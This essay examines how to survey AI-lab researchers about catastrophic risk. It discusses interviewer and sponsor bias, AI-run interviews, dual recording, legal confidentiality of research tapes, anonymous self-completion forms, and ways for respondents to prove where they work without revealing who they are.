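For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 to collect views that such experts mention over lunch but never write down. FAR AI, an alignment research non-profit, funded the project. Two of the 17 worked there, including its chief executive, who also commented on drafts.

Five of the 17 interviewees worked at frontier labs: three at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. McLean looked for a range of opinions and backgrounds, for seniority, and for people who were easy to track down. Everyone he asked already accepted to some extent that AI could be an existential risk, so the interviews couldn't show how common that belief is.

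The range of interviewees had one obvious gap, MIRI. McLean approached its members, but none was available, so nobody from MIRI could respond to the several interviewees who criticised it. In the discussion of *Big Picture AI Safety*, one reader complained that the list of interviewees leaned towards the labs, the funder Open Philanthropy and people close to them, who the reader thought were more optimistic than the rest of the field. Another pointed out that McLean had already said the sample might not be representative. Both were right, but readers can't learn from McLean's disclaimer which way the sample leans.

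McLean asked whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, how, and with what probability. Seven people accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight were not necessarily undecided, because not every topic came up in every interview. McLean warns that a count of seven therefore means at least seven people held the view and thought it important enough to bring up. An interviewer who had steered more conversations towards takeover would probably have counted more people on both sides.

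The questions also changed as the interviews went on, and people understood them differently. One chart shows how many major breakthroughs respondents thought would be needed before human-level AI. McLean asked some of them and, as he half-jokingly puts it, inferred the views of the others "from the vibe of the conversation". Readers can't tell which points on the chart are his impressions, though he says elsewhere that the project isn't a scientific survey.

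Interviews like these are good for finding disagreements that a survey team wouldn't have thought to ask about. McLean had expected more agreement with the standard views than he found. Some interviewees thought the safety movement had relied too much on theory and put people off with extreme opinions, while others thought it had helped the leading companies to race each other. Many were willing to criticise their own field to someone inside it, which suggests that people don't only tell a friendly interviewer what others in the field would like to hear.

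In AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, too, the interviewers contacted researchers they knew or knew of at labs, safety organisations and universities. Everyone they interviewed was concerned about AI risk and worked at least partly on reducing it. AI Impacts expects some substantive bias, both from whom it approached and from who agreed to be interviewed.

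The same few people also keep appearing in different sources of insider opinion. Neel Nanda, who signed the "right to warn" letter, and Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon in September 2026, both spoke to McLean. Someone who reads five such sources may be hearing from only a dozen people who like to explain their views.

### On camera, for an advocate

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems could escape human control, published filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12 at launch, according to SMARTmania.

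Palisade had a message to convey. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes the project as an attempt by people worried about AI to share their concerns directly with the public. According to SMARTmania, Palisade says it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that month. An employee who strongly disagreed with Coxon had little reason to give Palisade an interview on camera.

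Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". The interviewees also told Palisade that their fears were sincere and that labs celebrated people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

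Palisade admits in its FAQ, SMARTmania reports, that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The only former Anthropic employee in the series, Jeffrey Ladish, is Palisade's own leader. The podcast episode *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024) introduced him as its director two years before the series.

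The sponsor of a project like this can influence who agrees to take part, what they say, and which recordings the public sees. The choice of recordings could matter a lot. If the ten people in the unreleased interviews all thought the risk was negligible, a series in which everyone sounds alarmed would have come from a group in which only 55 per cent were. Palisade may release the other ten later, and there is no evidence that it held back sceptics, but the 12 videos can't show whether it did.

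The filmed interviews are better evidence for a narrower claim, that some current employees will voice strong fears under their own names. The posts that backed Coxon show this too. Ceron Uribe's remark comes close to criticising his own company, which is rarer, although he spoke of frontier labs in general.

According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers they should absolutely be suspicious of what she said, because a lab pays her. Viewers who have already discounted Palisade's claims because it is an advocate may also have to discount the interviewee's in the opposite direction.

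### Who should ask?

An interviewer who is a colleague has the best chance of being trusted. She knows the jargon, can tell when an answer is evasive, and hears things that outsiders don't, such as the private fears that Coxon described. But if Nora thinks her answer will affect how her team sees her, she has more reason to adjust it for a colleague she will keep working with than for a stranger she will never meet again. The pressure is greater if the colleague has strong opinions, because everyone already knows which answer she would like.

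An outside academic can leave afterwards and usually has no power over anyone's career, which makes a promise of confidentiality more believable. But outsiders have more trouble getting people to take part, as Gates's response rate shows. Rob Bensinger did much better with people in his own field, although he asked for two written answers, not an hour of their time. An academic may also not be neutral, since Gates was affiliated with Stanford but had a position to argue for.

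Advocates are well placed to collect testimony from worried staff, which is fine as long as viewers know who is asking. But their contacts are as unrepresentative as any referral chain, and a sceptical group would have the same problem. Filmed interviews with twelve cheerful engineers found by a company's press office would be just as poor a guide to opinion across a lab.

No one appears to have measured how large sponsor effects are for this population. A survey run jointly by two organisations, say a university and a safety group, could do so cheaply. Half the invitations would name the university first and the other half the safety group. Both versions would be true, and if response rates or answers differed by more than chance would explain, the order of the names would be the cause.

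The same approach works for interviewers. A team could recruit two interviewers who are worried about extinction and two who find the idea far-fetched, then randomly assign 100 respondents among them. If both pairs obtained similar averages, the interviewers' views would probably matter little. The test would be crude, because with the spread in AI Impacts' data and a ρ of 0.05, a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. But it would detect a large effect, and the sceptics would ask follow-up questions that the worried interviewers would not think of.

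An outside academic with no public position on the risk is probably the best person to ask for a percentage, if the survey needs an interviewer at all. A well-informed insider is likely to learn more about why people hold their views, and a second interviewer who disagrees with her would be a useful check.

### AI interviewers

A language model can now interview thousands of people at once by text and ask follow-up questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) tested one on 2,243 members of a paid online panel in the United States, with immigration and tariffs as the topics.

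The team randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the survey. Some only chose from fixed answers, such as "strongly agree". Others chose an answer and then explained it, either in response to a single fixed question ("Why do you hold this position on this issue?") or in a conversation with the AI. In the other two versions, the AI interview came before the fixed answers or replaced them. The team told the AI to avoid leading questions and to ask at most three follow-up questions, but it sometimes asked more.

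People wrote about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs when talking to the AI than in reply to the fixed question, which more than doubled the length of their answers. They also gave 0.6 to 0.8 more reasons on each issue. The AI-first version took a median of 14.5 minutes, compared with under 7 for the version with only fixed answers. Everyone received the same $3, yet people who talked to the AI were hardly less satisfied, and one wished the chat had gone on longer.

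But the conversation also changed some opinions. The team asked the fixed questions again at the end of the survey, and people who had picked an answer and then explained it to the AI gave answers further from the middle of the scale the second time. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the two partisan issues it covers may not be typical. The result is still worth taking seriously because this interviewer was instructed not to suggest answers, whereas Gates had openly presented arguments. Explaining an answer to a neutral listener may be enough to make people surer of it.

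On catastrophic risk, Nora might type 12, list her reasons to the AI and then feel that 20 was closer to the truth, while a sceptical colleague goes from 3 to 1. Their average would rise by 3 points, and their apparent disagreement would grow from 9 points to 19. As with Gates's interviews, the remedy is to treat the number from before the conversation as the main result. The later number is also worth collecting, to measure how the conversation changed people's answers.

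An AI interviewer never gets bored and can treat every respondent alike, so it should remove most of the variation between interviewers. But if a team uses one model with one set of instructions, the study again has a single interviewer, and any effect that model has on people's answers applies to everyone. Austin and colleagues estimated the computing cost at less than a cent per interview, so a team could write twenty sets of instructions for several models and assign them at random. It could then estimate how much the choice of interviewer matters, which is rarely affordable with human interviewers. Models from different companies may still share some habits, which this comparison would not reveal.

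Lab staff would care a great deal about which company's model interviews them, while respondents on a consumer panel have little reason to care when the questions are about tariffs. If Nora works at OpenAI and the interviewer runs on an OpenAI model, her answers about whether her employer's products could kill everyone would pass through her employer's servers. Austin and colleagues used OpenAI's service to analyse their transcripts, and they state that the company neither stored the data nor used it for training. That assurance may satisfy someone answering questions about immigration, but Nora would be relying on her employer's own assurance to protect her from her employer. A survey team could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers.

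## Does keeping two records of each interview help?

Even a neutral interviewer can write down the wrong answer, such as recording Nora's "five, maybe ten" as 5. Dual recording means keeping two independent records of the same interview, so that such mistakes show up as disagreements between them.

A second record catches recording errors well, but interviewers usually get single numbers right anyway. The larger danger with lab staff is that they adjust their answers before they speak, which a second record can't detect. Keeping one may even encourage this by giving them another file to worry about.

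### Who keeps the second record

The second record can come from another listener. The World Management Survey, which interviews managers by phone about how they run their organisations, calls this "double scoring". Its *WMS Methodology* describes a second interviewer who listens silently, scores the answers and then discusses them with the first. Each group of five interviewers has a supervisor who double-scores a large share of their calls (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021, *World Management Survey at 18*). A full survey costs $300 to $500 per interview, including double scoring. For the records to be independent, both listeners have to write down their scores before they talk.

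A second listener means one more person knows Nora's answer, and in a field this small she may run into them at a conference next month. *Recording Technologies and the Interview in Sociology, 1920-2000* (Lee, 2004) describes how the sociologist Herbert Blumer handled a similar problem in the 1930s. He seated a stenographer behind his interviewees, who knew someone was taking notes but couldn't see the person. The modern equivalent is a note-taker on a video call with the camera off, though Nora might like that even less than a visible note-taker.

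An audio recording can replace the second listener or back them up. In *The unseen epidemic*, a study of trauma and loneliness among women in midlife, one researcher asked the questions while another took notes, and they recorded the interview unless the participant objected. But a recording only helps catch errors in the notes if someone compares the two. Yan (2026) reports in *Responsible AI to Advance Survey Design and Data Collection* that survey organisations now routinely record interviews but listen to only a small proportion of them.

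Software can transcribe the rest. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, cite error rates of around 5 per cent of words for the best English systems, and about 11 per cent for live transcription. Getting a word like "basically" wrong matters little, but writing "fifty" for "fifteen" matters much more.

The respondent can also keep the second record herself. Nora could write her number on a card while the interviewer notes what she said aloud, or the interviewer could send her the notes or transcript to correct. Only Nora can point out that her "ten" referred to extinction alone. But if the notes say 12 and she changes it to 5 the next day, the interviewer may have misheard her, or she may have started to worry about who else could read it. Researchers should keep both numbers and ask her why she changed it. They should also avoid sending the notes to her work email.

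### Which mistakes show up

Smyth and Olson (2020) checked how accurately interviewers recorded answers in a US telephone survey. Interviewers recorded numerical answers correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. On one question, respondents could give several answers and the interviewer had to pick the matching categories; accuracy there was only 49 per cent. When respondents gave longer answers in their own words, interviewers captured the themes about 90 per cent of the time, but captured both the themes and the details only about 70 per cent of the time.

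So a second record is probably more important for a question like "which AI risks worry you most?" than for a request for a probability. Accuracy was also generally lower when interviewers probed or gave feedback, which is a problem because follow-up questions are the main reason to use an interviewer instead of a form.

People often hedge when they give a probability of catastrophe. If someone says "five, maybe ten", one note-taker might write 5 and another 10, although both heard the answer correctly. Their disagreement shows that the answer was ambiguous, and the best remedy is to ask the interviewee which number they meant before the call ends. A second coder would also have been useful to McLean, who placed some of his interviewees on a chart by the "vibe" of the conversation, because we would then know how often another listener would have placed them differently.

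The most detailed comparison of notes and audio, *Conducting in-depth interviews with and without voice recorders* (Rutakumwa, Mugisha and colleagues, 2019), used 60 interviews with older people receiving HIV treatment in rural Uganda. The interviewers wrote up each conversation from notes and memory, preferably the same day and without listening to the recording, and someone else transcribed the audio. The transcripts were twice as long on average, but the team judged that the write-ups covered the main themes about as well.

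The notes were less accurate on numbers. One man said on tape that his quality of life would be 90 per cent if he weren't in pain, and the interviewer wrote 100. Another gave a blood count of about 560, but the notes have 500. These errors hardly matter in a study of how people live with HIV, but they would matter in a survey of p(doom), where the number is the main result.

This study probably makes notes look better than they usually are. Both interviewers had more than 20 years of experience, and they compared their own notes with the transcripts themselves before four colleagues checked the comparison. A postdoc doing her first set of interviews may miss more.

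Comparing the two records won't reveal mistakes made before Nora speaks, because both will agree on what she said. Audio might at least let a listener hear that the interviewer asked a leading question.

### How much disagreement matters

Suppose two people independently listen to 100 interviews and record whether each respondent put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

| | Second recorder: yes | Second recorder: no | Total |
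|---|---|---|---|
| First recorder: yes | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| First recorder: no | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers. That sounds good, but two people who weren't listening at all would sometimes agree by luck. If the first wrote "yes" at random 45 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent of the time, both would write "yes" for 18 per cent of answers (0.45 × 0.40) and "no" for 33 per cent (0.55 × 0.60). They would agree 51 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

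kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers often call values between about 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", but we can't tell from that label how wrong the survey's result might be.

The first recorder would report that 45 per cent of respondents are worried, and the second 40 per cent. The share would be 50 per cent if every disputed answer were really a "yes", and 35 per cent if every one were a "no". With audio recordings, a third person could settle the 15 disputes in an afternoon. The 10 to 5 split doesn't prove that either recorder leans towards one answer, since 15 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time.

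If each recorder gets about 8 per cent of answers wrong, independently and equally often in both directions, they will disagree on about 15 answers in 100. They will both be wrong about the same answer less than once in 100, so settling the disagreements would remove nearly all the errors. In practice their mistakes won't be fully independent, because both recorders can mishear the same mumbled answer in the same way.

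When nearly half of respondents hold a view, these errors barely affect the total, because most of the false "yes" and false "no" answers cancel out. Sampling error is much larger, at about 10 points either way with 100 respondents drawn at random from a large population. But if only 5 per cent of respondents put the risk at 50 per cent or more, a single recorder who got 8 per cent of answers wrong in each direction would report about 12 per cent. The false "yes" answers would far outnumber the false "no" answers, because most respondents don't hold that view.

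Raw agreement is especially misleading when few people hold a view. If both recorders had written "yes" 5 times and "no" 80 times, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85 answers, but kappa would be only 0.32.

### Does a recorder change the answers?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people in its household spending survey whether it may record parts of the interview. In the third quarter of 2022, 64 per cent agreed, according to *Impact of CARI on Data Quality in the CE Interview Survey* (Welsh and McBride, 2024). Of those who said no, 9.2 per cent also refused to give their salary, compared with 1.8 per cent of those who said yes.

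Welsh and McBride conclude that most of the difference comes from who agrees to be recorded, and that there is only weak evidence that recording changes what people do. The bureau had seen a similar gap in a 2021 trial, when interviewers asked for permission to record but then recorded nobody. The people who refused had also reported lower spending in their previous interview, before anyone had mentioned recording.

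For a survey of lab staff, refusals to be recorded may be the bigger problem. A study that insists on audio will lose the people who refuse, and they may be the ones with the most sensitive answers. A high consent rate can hide this loss. *Moral Distress, Mental Health, and Risk and Resilience Factors Among Military Personnel* reports that 52 of 53 Canadian military personnel interviewed about their work in care homes during the pandemic agreed to audio recording. But only about 8 per cent of those eligible had responded to the request for interviews, so many of the people who would have objected to a recorder may not have responded at all.

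In the classic 1956 study of whether recording changes answers, researchers taped 700 of 1,000 interviews and found little difference between the taped and untaped answers, according to Lee. That is only mildly reassuring today, because recordings can now be posted online. Lee also suspects a "hierarchy of suspicion", in which people with status or power are more conscious of speaking on the record, though he finds it hard to say how much this biases results. A senior researcher at a company in the news every day is probably near the top of that hierarchy.

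People don't necessarily forget the recorder is there, either. Speakers mentioned it in 18 of the 64 recorded conversations in *Qualitative and Quantitative Evidence Regarding the Intrusiveness of Recording Devices*. These weren't survey interviews, and someone can joke about a microphone without changing their opinions. In the Ugandan study, an 80-year-old woman asked the interviewer to turn the recorder off before she explained why she hated sharing a toilet with her grown-up children, so only the notes preserved what she said.

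Recording may change the interviewer's behaviour more than the respondent's. In *The Effects of Respondents' Consent to Be Recorded on Interview Length*, a national panel study recorded a random third of its interviews without telling interviewers which ones. Data quality improved when interviewers knew they might be recorded, but the interviews also took longer.

In other projects, the Ugandan researchers got some of these benefits without recording anyone vulnerable. Trainee interviewers taped practice interviews, wrote them up without listening to the tape, and compared the two versions with a supervisor. They began the real interviews, without a recorder, once their notes were good enough. A team studying lab staff could train its interviewers the same way on academic volunteers, who have less to lose if a tape gets out.

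### The Belfast tapes

Boston College's Belfast Project recorded former members of paramilitary groups, including the Provisional IRA and the loyalist Ulster Volunteer Force, talking about the conflict in Northern Ireland. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a lawyer for the project's researchers later told a court that confidentiality was "what made possible" the project.

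In 2011 the British authorities sought some of the tapes for their investigation into the abduction and killing of Jean McConville, whom the IRA had allegedly suspected of being an informer. Courthouse News reported that the subpoenas covered interviews with two former IRA members, Brendan Hughes and Dolours Price, and any others that contained information about McConville's death. The college handed over the Hughes interviews because Hughes had died, but went to court to protect the rest.

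The college mostly lost. A federal judge read the material in private and ordered the college to release it. The project's director, Ed Moloney, and its researcher Anthony McIntyre, a former IRA member, brought their own case and also lost. The appeal court relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes*, a 1972 Supreme Court decision that reporters have no general right to hide their sources from a grand jury. In 2013 the same appeal court narrowed the order against the college to 11 interviews.

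The interviewees may not have known how weak the promise was. A college spokesman told Inside Higher Ed that the contract Moloney signed made clear that American law limited confidentiality, but that the agreements with the interviewees left this out. He called the omission a "shared regret".

Police have little reason to want Nora's answer, because she is making a forecast, while the Belfast interviewees were describing a war in which people had committed murders. A lawsuit is a more plausible threat. Someone suing a lab over harm from one of its models might want a recording of the lab's own engineer saying she expected something like this to happen.

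### What the law protects

American researchers have no general right to keep their interviews from a court. Judges weigh the need for the information against confidentiality and the First Amendment, but they have never settled which factors count. *Who's Quashing Who?* (2014) argues that this leads to inconsistent decisions. Most states have shield laws that protect journalists' sources. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, these laws generally don't cover academics and wouldn't apply in federal court.

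Researchers sometimes succeed in protecting their interviews. In 1998 Microsoft, which was fighting an antitrust case, tried to obtain two business professors' interviews with employees of its rival Netscape, and the court refused to make the professors hand them over. That case, *Cusumano v. Microsoft*, is much closer to a survey of lab staff than the Belfast Project is, because a company in a lawsuit wanted to know what another technology company's employees had told academics. *Judge Young Rules Against BC In The Project Belfast Case*, a lawyer's post on the blog Letters Blogatory, describes it as the college's best precedent too, but says that courts had since become much more hostile to researchers' confidentiality claims when the government wants the records.

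The strongest protection is a federal Certificate of Confidentiality, which bars researchers from disclosing sensitive, identifiable records in most legal proceedings unless the person identified consents. The National Institutes of Health issues these certificates mainly for health research, so a team surveying engineers about extinction risk would have to persuade the agency that its work qualified. A certificate also doesn't prevent leaks caused by hacking or a colleague's carelessness.

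Researchers could compare the two records on the day of the interview, settle any disputes, then delete the audio and keep only the agreed answer, so that they have no recording to hand over. They have to write this schedule into the study plan from the start, because destroying records after a subpoena arrives can be a crime. Deleting the audio also prevents anyone from checking the coding later, which readers of Gates's published transcripts can do.

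Copies in other places are easy to forget. *Interview Data* advises researchers to check who can see files on a transcription service and to delete them from its website afterwards. For interviews with lab staff, the safest option is transcription software that runs on the team's own computers, as with AI interviewers.

For long answers, a trained note-taker and a recording that is soon deleted are probably worth the risk if the respondent agrees to both. A single probability doesn't need either, because Nora can type the number herself.

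## Does anonymous self-completion produce franker answers?

Nora, the invented lab researcher, can type her 20 per cent into a web form instead of telling an interviewer. Survey researchers call this self-completion. Self-completion doesn't make her anonymous, because a team that sends her a personal link will know the answer is hers.

Tourangeau and Yan (2007) concluded in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of the research, that people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties. A web form removes the interviewer, but Nora may still worry about repercussions from her employer unless the team offers her anonymity and she believes the offer.

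Self-completion has generally produced franker answers in experiments. The evidence for anonymity is more mixed, and anonymity is hard to provide in a population as small as the staff of one lab.

### Typing an answer instead of saying it

In most studies of frankness, researchers don't know the truth, so they treat whichever method gets more admissions as the more honest one. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2008) instead checked recent graduates' answers against their university's records. The researchers randomly assigned each graduate to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form, and asked about their time as students, including things they might prefer to hide, such as poor marks. Graduates admitted more and answered more accurately on the web form than to the interviewer, with the automated system in between.

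Studies without records mostly agree. Tourangeau and Yan compared seven experiments on illegal drug use, and self-completion raised the share of people who admitted it by a median of 30 per cent, according to Qualtrics' *How to Ask Sensitive Survey Questions* (2018). Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, lists comparisons on a wider range of subjects:

| Question | Self-completion | Interviewer | Self-completed figure divided by interview figure |
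|---|---|---|---|
| Ever smoked 100 cigarettes | Text message | Telephone | 1.08 |
| Ever convicted of a crime | Postal form | Face to face | 1.16 |
| Ever used marijuana | Automated voice | Telephone | 1.26 |
| Ever used marijuana | Computer with recorded questions | Face to face | 1.48 |
| Same-gender sexual experience | Automated voice | Telephone | 1.56 |
| Ever used cocaine | Computer with recorded questions | Face to face | 1.81 |
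| Number of sexual partners | Computer with recorded questions | Face to face | 1.93 |

Every ratio is above 1, but a ratio can make a small change look large. If 4 per cent of people admit to an interviewer that they have used cocaine, a ratio of 1.81 raises the figure to about 7 per cent.

People also shade their opinions, and a forecast of catastrophe is an opinion. ICMA, an association of local government managers, describes a Pew Research Center comparison in which people on the telephone were 18 percentage points more likely than people on the web to report being satisfied with their family, and 14 points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. Embarrassment may not explain all of these differences, because hearing a list of options is different from reading one.

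These results probably apply to lab staff in broad terms. Yan cites two studies in which people with more education gave less candid answers, which is a concern for a survey of people with doctorates. But drug users all have a reason to underreport, while some lab staff may feel pressure to overstate the risk and others to understate it, and these effects may cancel out in the average. A team that judged its web form by whether the average rose could therefore wrongly conclude that the form had not made answers franker.

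An interviewer can stay in the conversation while the respondent enters the sensitive answer herself. *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics* describes an experiment in the rural Philippines, where a team asked people about reporting insurgents to the police. Some answered aloud and others entered their answers themselves. The paper reports that self-entry gave answers at least as accurate as speech and that more people were willing to answer. Reporting insurgents is much more dangerous than giving a forecast about AI, so the method can apparently work even when respondents have serious reasons to be careful. On a video call, Nora's interviewer could send her a link for entering the one number and discuss her reasoning afterwards.

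The design of the form also affects answers. Yan reports an experiment in which people gave their number of sexual partners over five years. The average was 2.62 when the options stopped at "5 and more", 3.12 with a blank box, and 5.33 when the options ran up to "100 and more". People evidently inferred from the options what a normal answer was. Nora's 20 per cent will look eccentric on a form that offers "0–1, 1–2, 2–5, more than 5 per cent" and cautious on one that runs in steps of 20 up to 100.

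Qualtrics recommends ranges because people find them less intrusive than exact figures. The survey team can get much of that benefit without suggesting an answer by providing a blank box for the number and grouping the responses into ranges before anyone outside the team sees them.

Some survey teams also try to reassure respondents with an introduction, such as "almost everyone has probably committed vandalism at one time or another". Yan lists 13 tests of such introductions. Admissions rose in eight and fell in five. Introducing a question about extinction with "many researchers think the risk is high" would bias the results by leading respondents toward that answer.

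### Does leaving out the name help?

To measure the effect of anonymity, researchers have to give everyone the same self-completed form and vary only whether it can be traced to the respondent. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, gave questionnaires to 611 British military personnel deployed in Iraq in early 2009. About half the forms had spaces for a name, service number, date of birth and home address, and the rest had none of these. The team promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers, so the study compared anonymous forms with confidential ones.

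On the anonymous forms, 4.8 per cent of people (15) had scores that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1.7 per cent (5) on the named forms. Some statements about seeking help produced larger gaps. For example, 46.6 per cent on the anonymous forms and 34.2 per cent on the named ones agreed that they "would be seen as weak". But about 41 per cent on both forms agreed that seeking help "would affect my career". Only three of the 11 differences were statistically significant, though ten went in the same direction.

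All but one of the 612 people approached took part, so a difference in who replied can't explain the results. The team alternated the forms instead of randomising them, but saw nobody swap forms. This is fairly good evidence that some employees hold back when their name is on the page, even when promised confidentiality. Lab staff are also accountable to an employer, but they won't be gathered in a room and handed a form, and they would be giving forecasts, which are less personal than symptoms.

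The study also hints at whether employees believe such promises. Sixteen people left out their sex on the anonymous form, but nobody did on the named form. They may have been careless, or they may have realised that a woman of a certain rank and age would be easy to identify. On both forms, about a quarter of the personnel thought that a visit to a mental health professional would not stay confidential. If a similar share of lab staff distrust a survey team, those staff will give guarded answers whatever they are promised.

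A study of American veterans gave a less clear result. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, posted a questionnaire about sexual abuse, combat and mental health to 324 men who had served around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. Each man was randomly assigned to one of three levels of privacy. In the least private, the form carried a personal code. In the middle one, only the return envelope carried the code, and staff separated it from the form on arrival. In the most private, the man posted an unmarked form in an unmarked envelope and sent a coded postcard separately, so nobody could link him to his answers.

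| | Code on form | Code on envelope | Separate postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied | 56.0% | 63.3% | 62.3% |
| Reported sexual abuse | 14.8% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Reported physical abuse in childhood | 57.4% | 59.4% | 75.8% |
| Used veterans' mental health care in the past year, according to official records | 54.1% | 65.2% | 33.3% |

Reports of sexual abuse peaked in the middle column, but reports of both kinds of abuse should have risen from left to right if anonymity simply made men franker. The last row comes from official records, so it can't depend on frankness, but it still varies by a factor of two. This shows that the three arrangements produced different mixes of respondents, which helps to explain the peak. Part of the difference is due to chance, as the postcard group included fewer users of mental health care from the start. Murdoch and colleagues warn that the method with the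 highest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate, because it may just have attracted more people with something to report.

Anonymity can also make people careless, because those who can't be held to account have less reason to think about their answers as well as less reason to lie. In three experiments by Lelkes and colleagues (2012), college students sometimes reported more undesirable things about themselves when completely anonymous, but their answers were consistently less accurate and they put less effort into the questionnaire.

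The veterans' data allow a small check on this idea, because the researchers could compare the men's reports of receiving disability benefits with the official record. In every group, fewer men reported benefits than the record showed. The gap was 15 percentage points with a code on the form, 12 with a code on the envelope, and 21 with the separate postcard. The postcard group, which was the most anonymous, was the least accurate, as Lelkes and colleagues would predict, but with 61 to 69 men in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

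Anonymity is probably still worth having in a survey of lab staff. The students had little to fear and little reason to care about the questions, while Nora has a job to protect and has likely thought about the subject before. Carelessness is also easier to detect than fear. A team can ask for the chance of extinction by 2050 and by 2100 on separate pages, and anyone who gives a higher figure for 2050 wasn't paying attention.

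Anonymity probably won't solve non-response, however. Privacy made no detectable difference to whether the veterans replied, while giving them $20 instead of $10 raised the response rate from 52.8 to 68.1 per cent. The cash came with the questionnaire, so nobody needed to know who had replied in order to pay them. A team that pays people after they reply needs a way to send the money without linking it to their answers.

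### A survey for insiders

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) applies many of these ideas in its 2026 survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. Respondents complete it online and can skip any question, including the one about their employer. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey.

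AIWI asks whether staff are aware of concerns that could be raised, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use to report them. It doesn't list a probability of extinction among its topics. Fear of the employer is part of what AIWI is studying, but it is also a source of error, because the staff whose answers AIWI most needs are those too frightened to take the survey. An organisation known for helping whistleblowers will also attract people with a grievance, which matters when interpreting the report AIWI plans to publish.

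On the page, AIWI asks people to use a personal device and a private network, and provides a code they can scan with a phone if they are reading at work. It also promises not to compare or rank companies, so that nobody has a reason to make their own employer look good.

Respondents can also book an interview, but the advice for doing so anonymously is weaker. AIWI suggests using an email alias and gives several ways to create one. One is to add "+survey" to a Gmail username, which makes filtering convenient but leaves the original username visible in the address. Another is Apple's Hide My Email, which hides the name by generating a random address.

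The most important conflict is about metadata, meaning data about how and when someone took the survey. At the top of the page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection". Read literally, that promise contradicts the FAQ, where AIWI says it will "monitor metadata on survey completion and inconsistent navigation patterns" to check whether respondents really work at a lab.

AIWI may use "metadata" in different senses. Survey software can record how long someone spends on each page, and whether they jump back and forth, without storing an internet address or anything about the device. AIWI may collect only this kind of data, which doesn't identify people directly, and use it to spot bots and people clicking at random.

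Timings can sometimes identify a respondent, though. If the software stores exactly when Nora finished, and she used the office network against AIWI's advice, her employer could compare that time with its own records of who visited the site. It is safer to store only the number of minutes she took, rounded. Many lab staff build software for a living, so they will notice the discrepancy, and the promise only works if they believe it. AIWI could resolve the conflict with two sentences listing what the software stores and when AIWI deletes it.

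Besides its insider questions, AIWI checks which recruitment route brought respondents in and removes sets of answers that contradict each other.

How well the insider questions protect the sample depends on how many outsiders take the survey. Suppose 300 real employees and 100 outsiders take it, and the questions catch 90 per cent of the outsiders while wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of the employees. The team keeps 285 employees and 10 outsiders, so outsiders make up about 3 per cent of the sample. If someone posts the link on a busy forum and 2,000 outsiders take the survey instead, 200 of them will get through and make up 41 per cent of the sample.

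Insider questions also reduce anonymity. If only OpenAI staff would know the answer to a question, anyone who answers it correctly reveals to the researchers that she works there, even if she left the company box blank.

### Proving where you work without saying who you are

A stricter check would require everyone to prove their employment without alerting their employer or linking their identity to their answers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* offers no real solution, but partial ones exist.

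The veterans posted a card separately from their answer form. The team could see from the cards who had replied and from the forms what people had answered, but nothing linked a card to a form. A man could therefore post two forms and one card, or one form and two cards. A one-time token prevents this. It is a random code that lets its holder submit one set of answers and then stops working.

The simplest way to distribute tokens is by hand. At a conference, an assistant could check Nora's staff badge and let her draw a sealed envelope from a box of several hundred, each containing a different code. The survey accepts only these codes, and nobody else knows which one she drew. This method needs no mathematics, but it reaches only people who attend conferences.

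A team running an online survey could split the work between two organisations. A university would check who is eligible and hand out codes, and a separate survey company would collect the answers. The university would know that Nora has code 8F3K, and the company would know that 8F3K answered 20, but neither could link Nora to her answer unless they compared records. A suspicious engineer would realise that a court could order both to hand over their files.

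With a blind signature, respondents don't have to trust the university and the survey team not to compare records. The cryptographer David Chaum devised it in the 1980s. Suppose Nora writes a random code on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The university checks her badge and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. At home she opens the envelope and has a signed code the university has never seen. She submits it with her answers, and the survey team accepts it because the signature is genuine.

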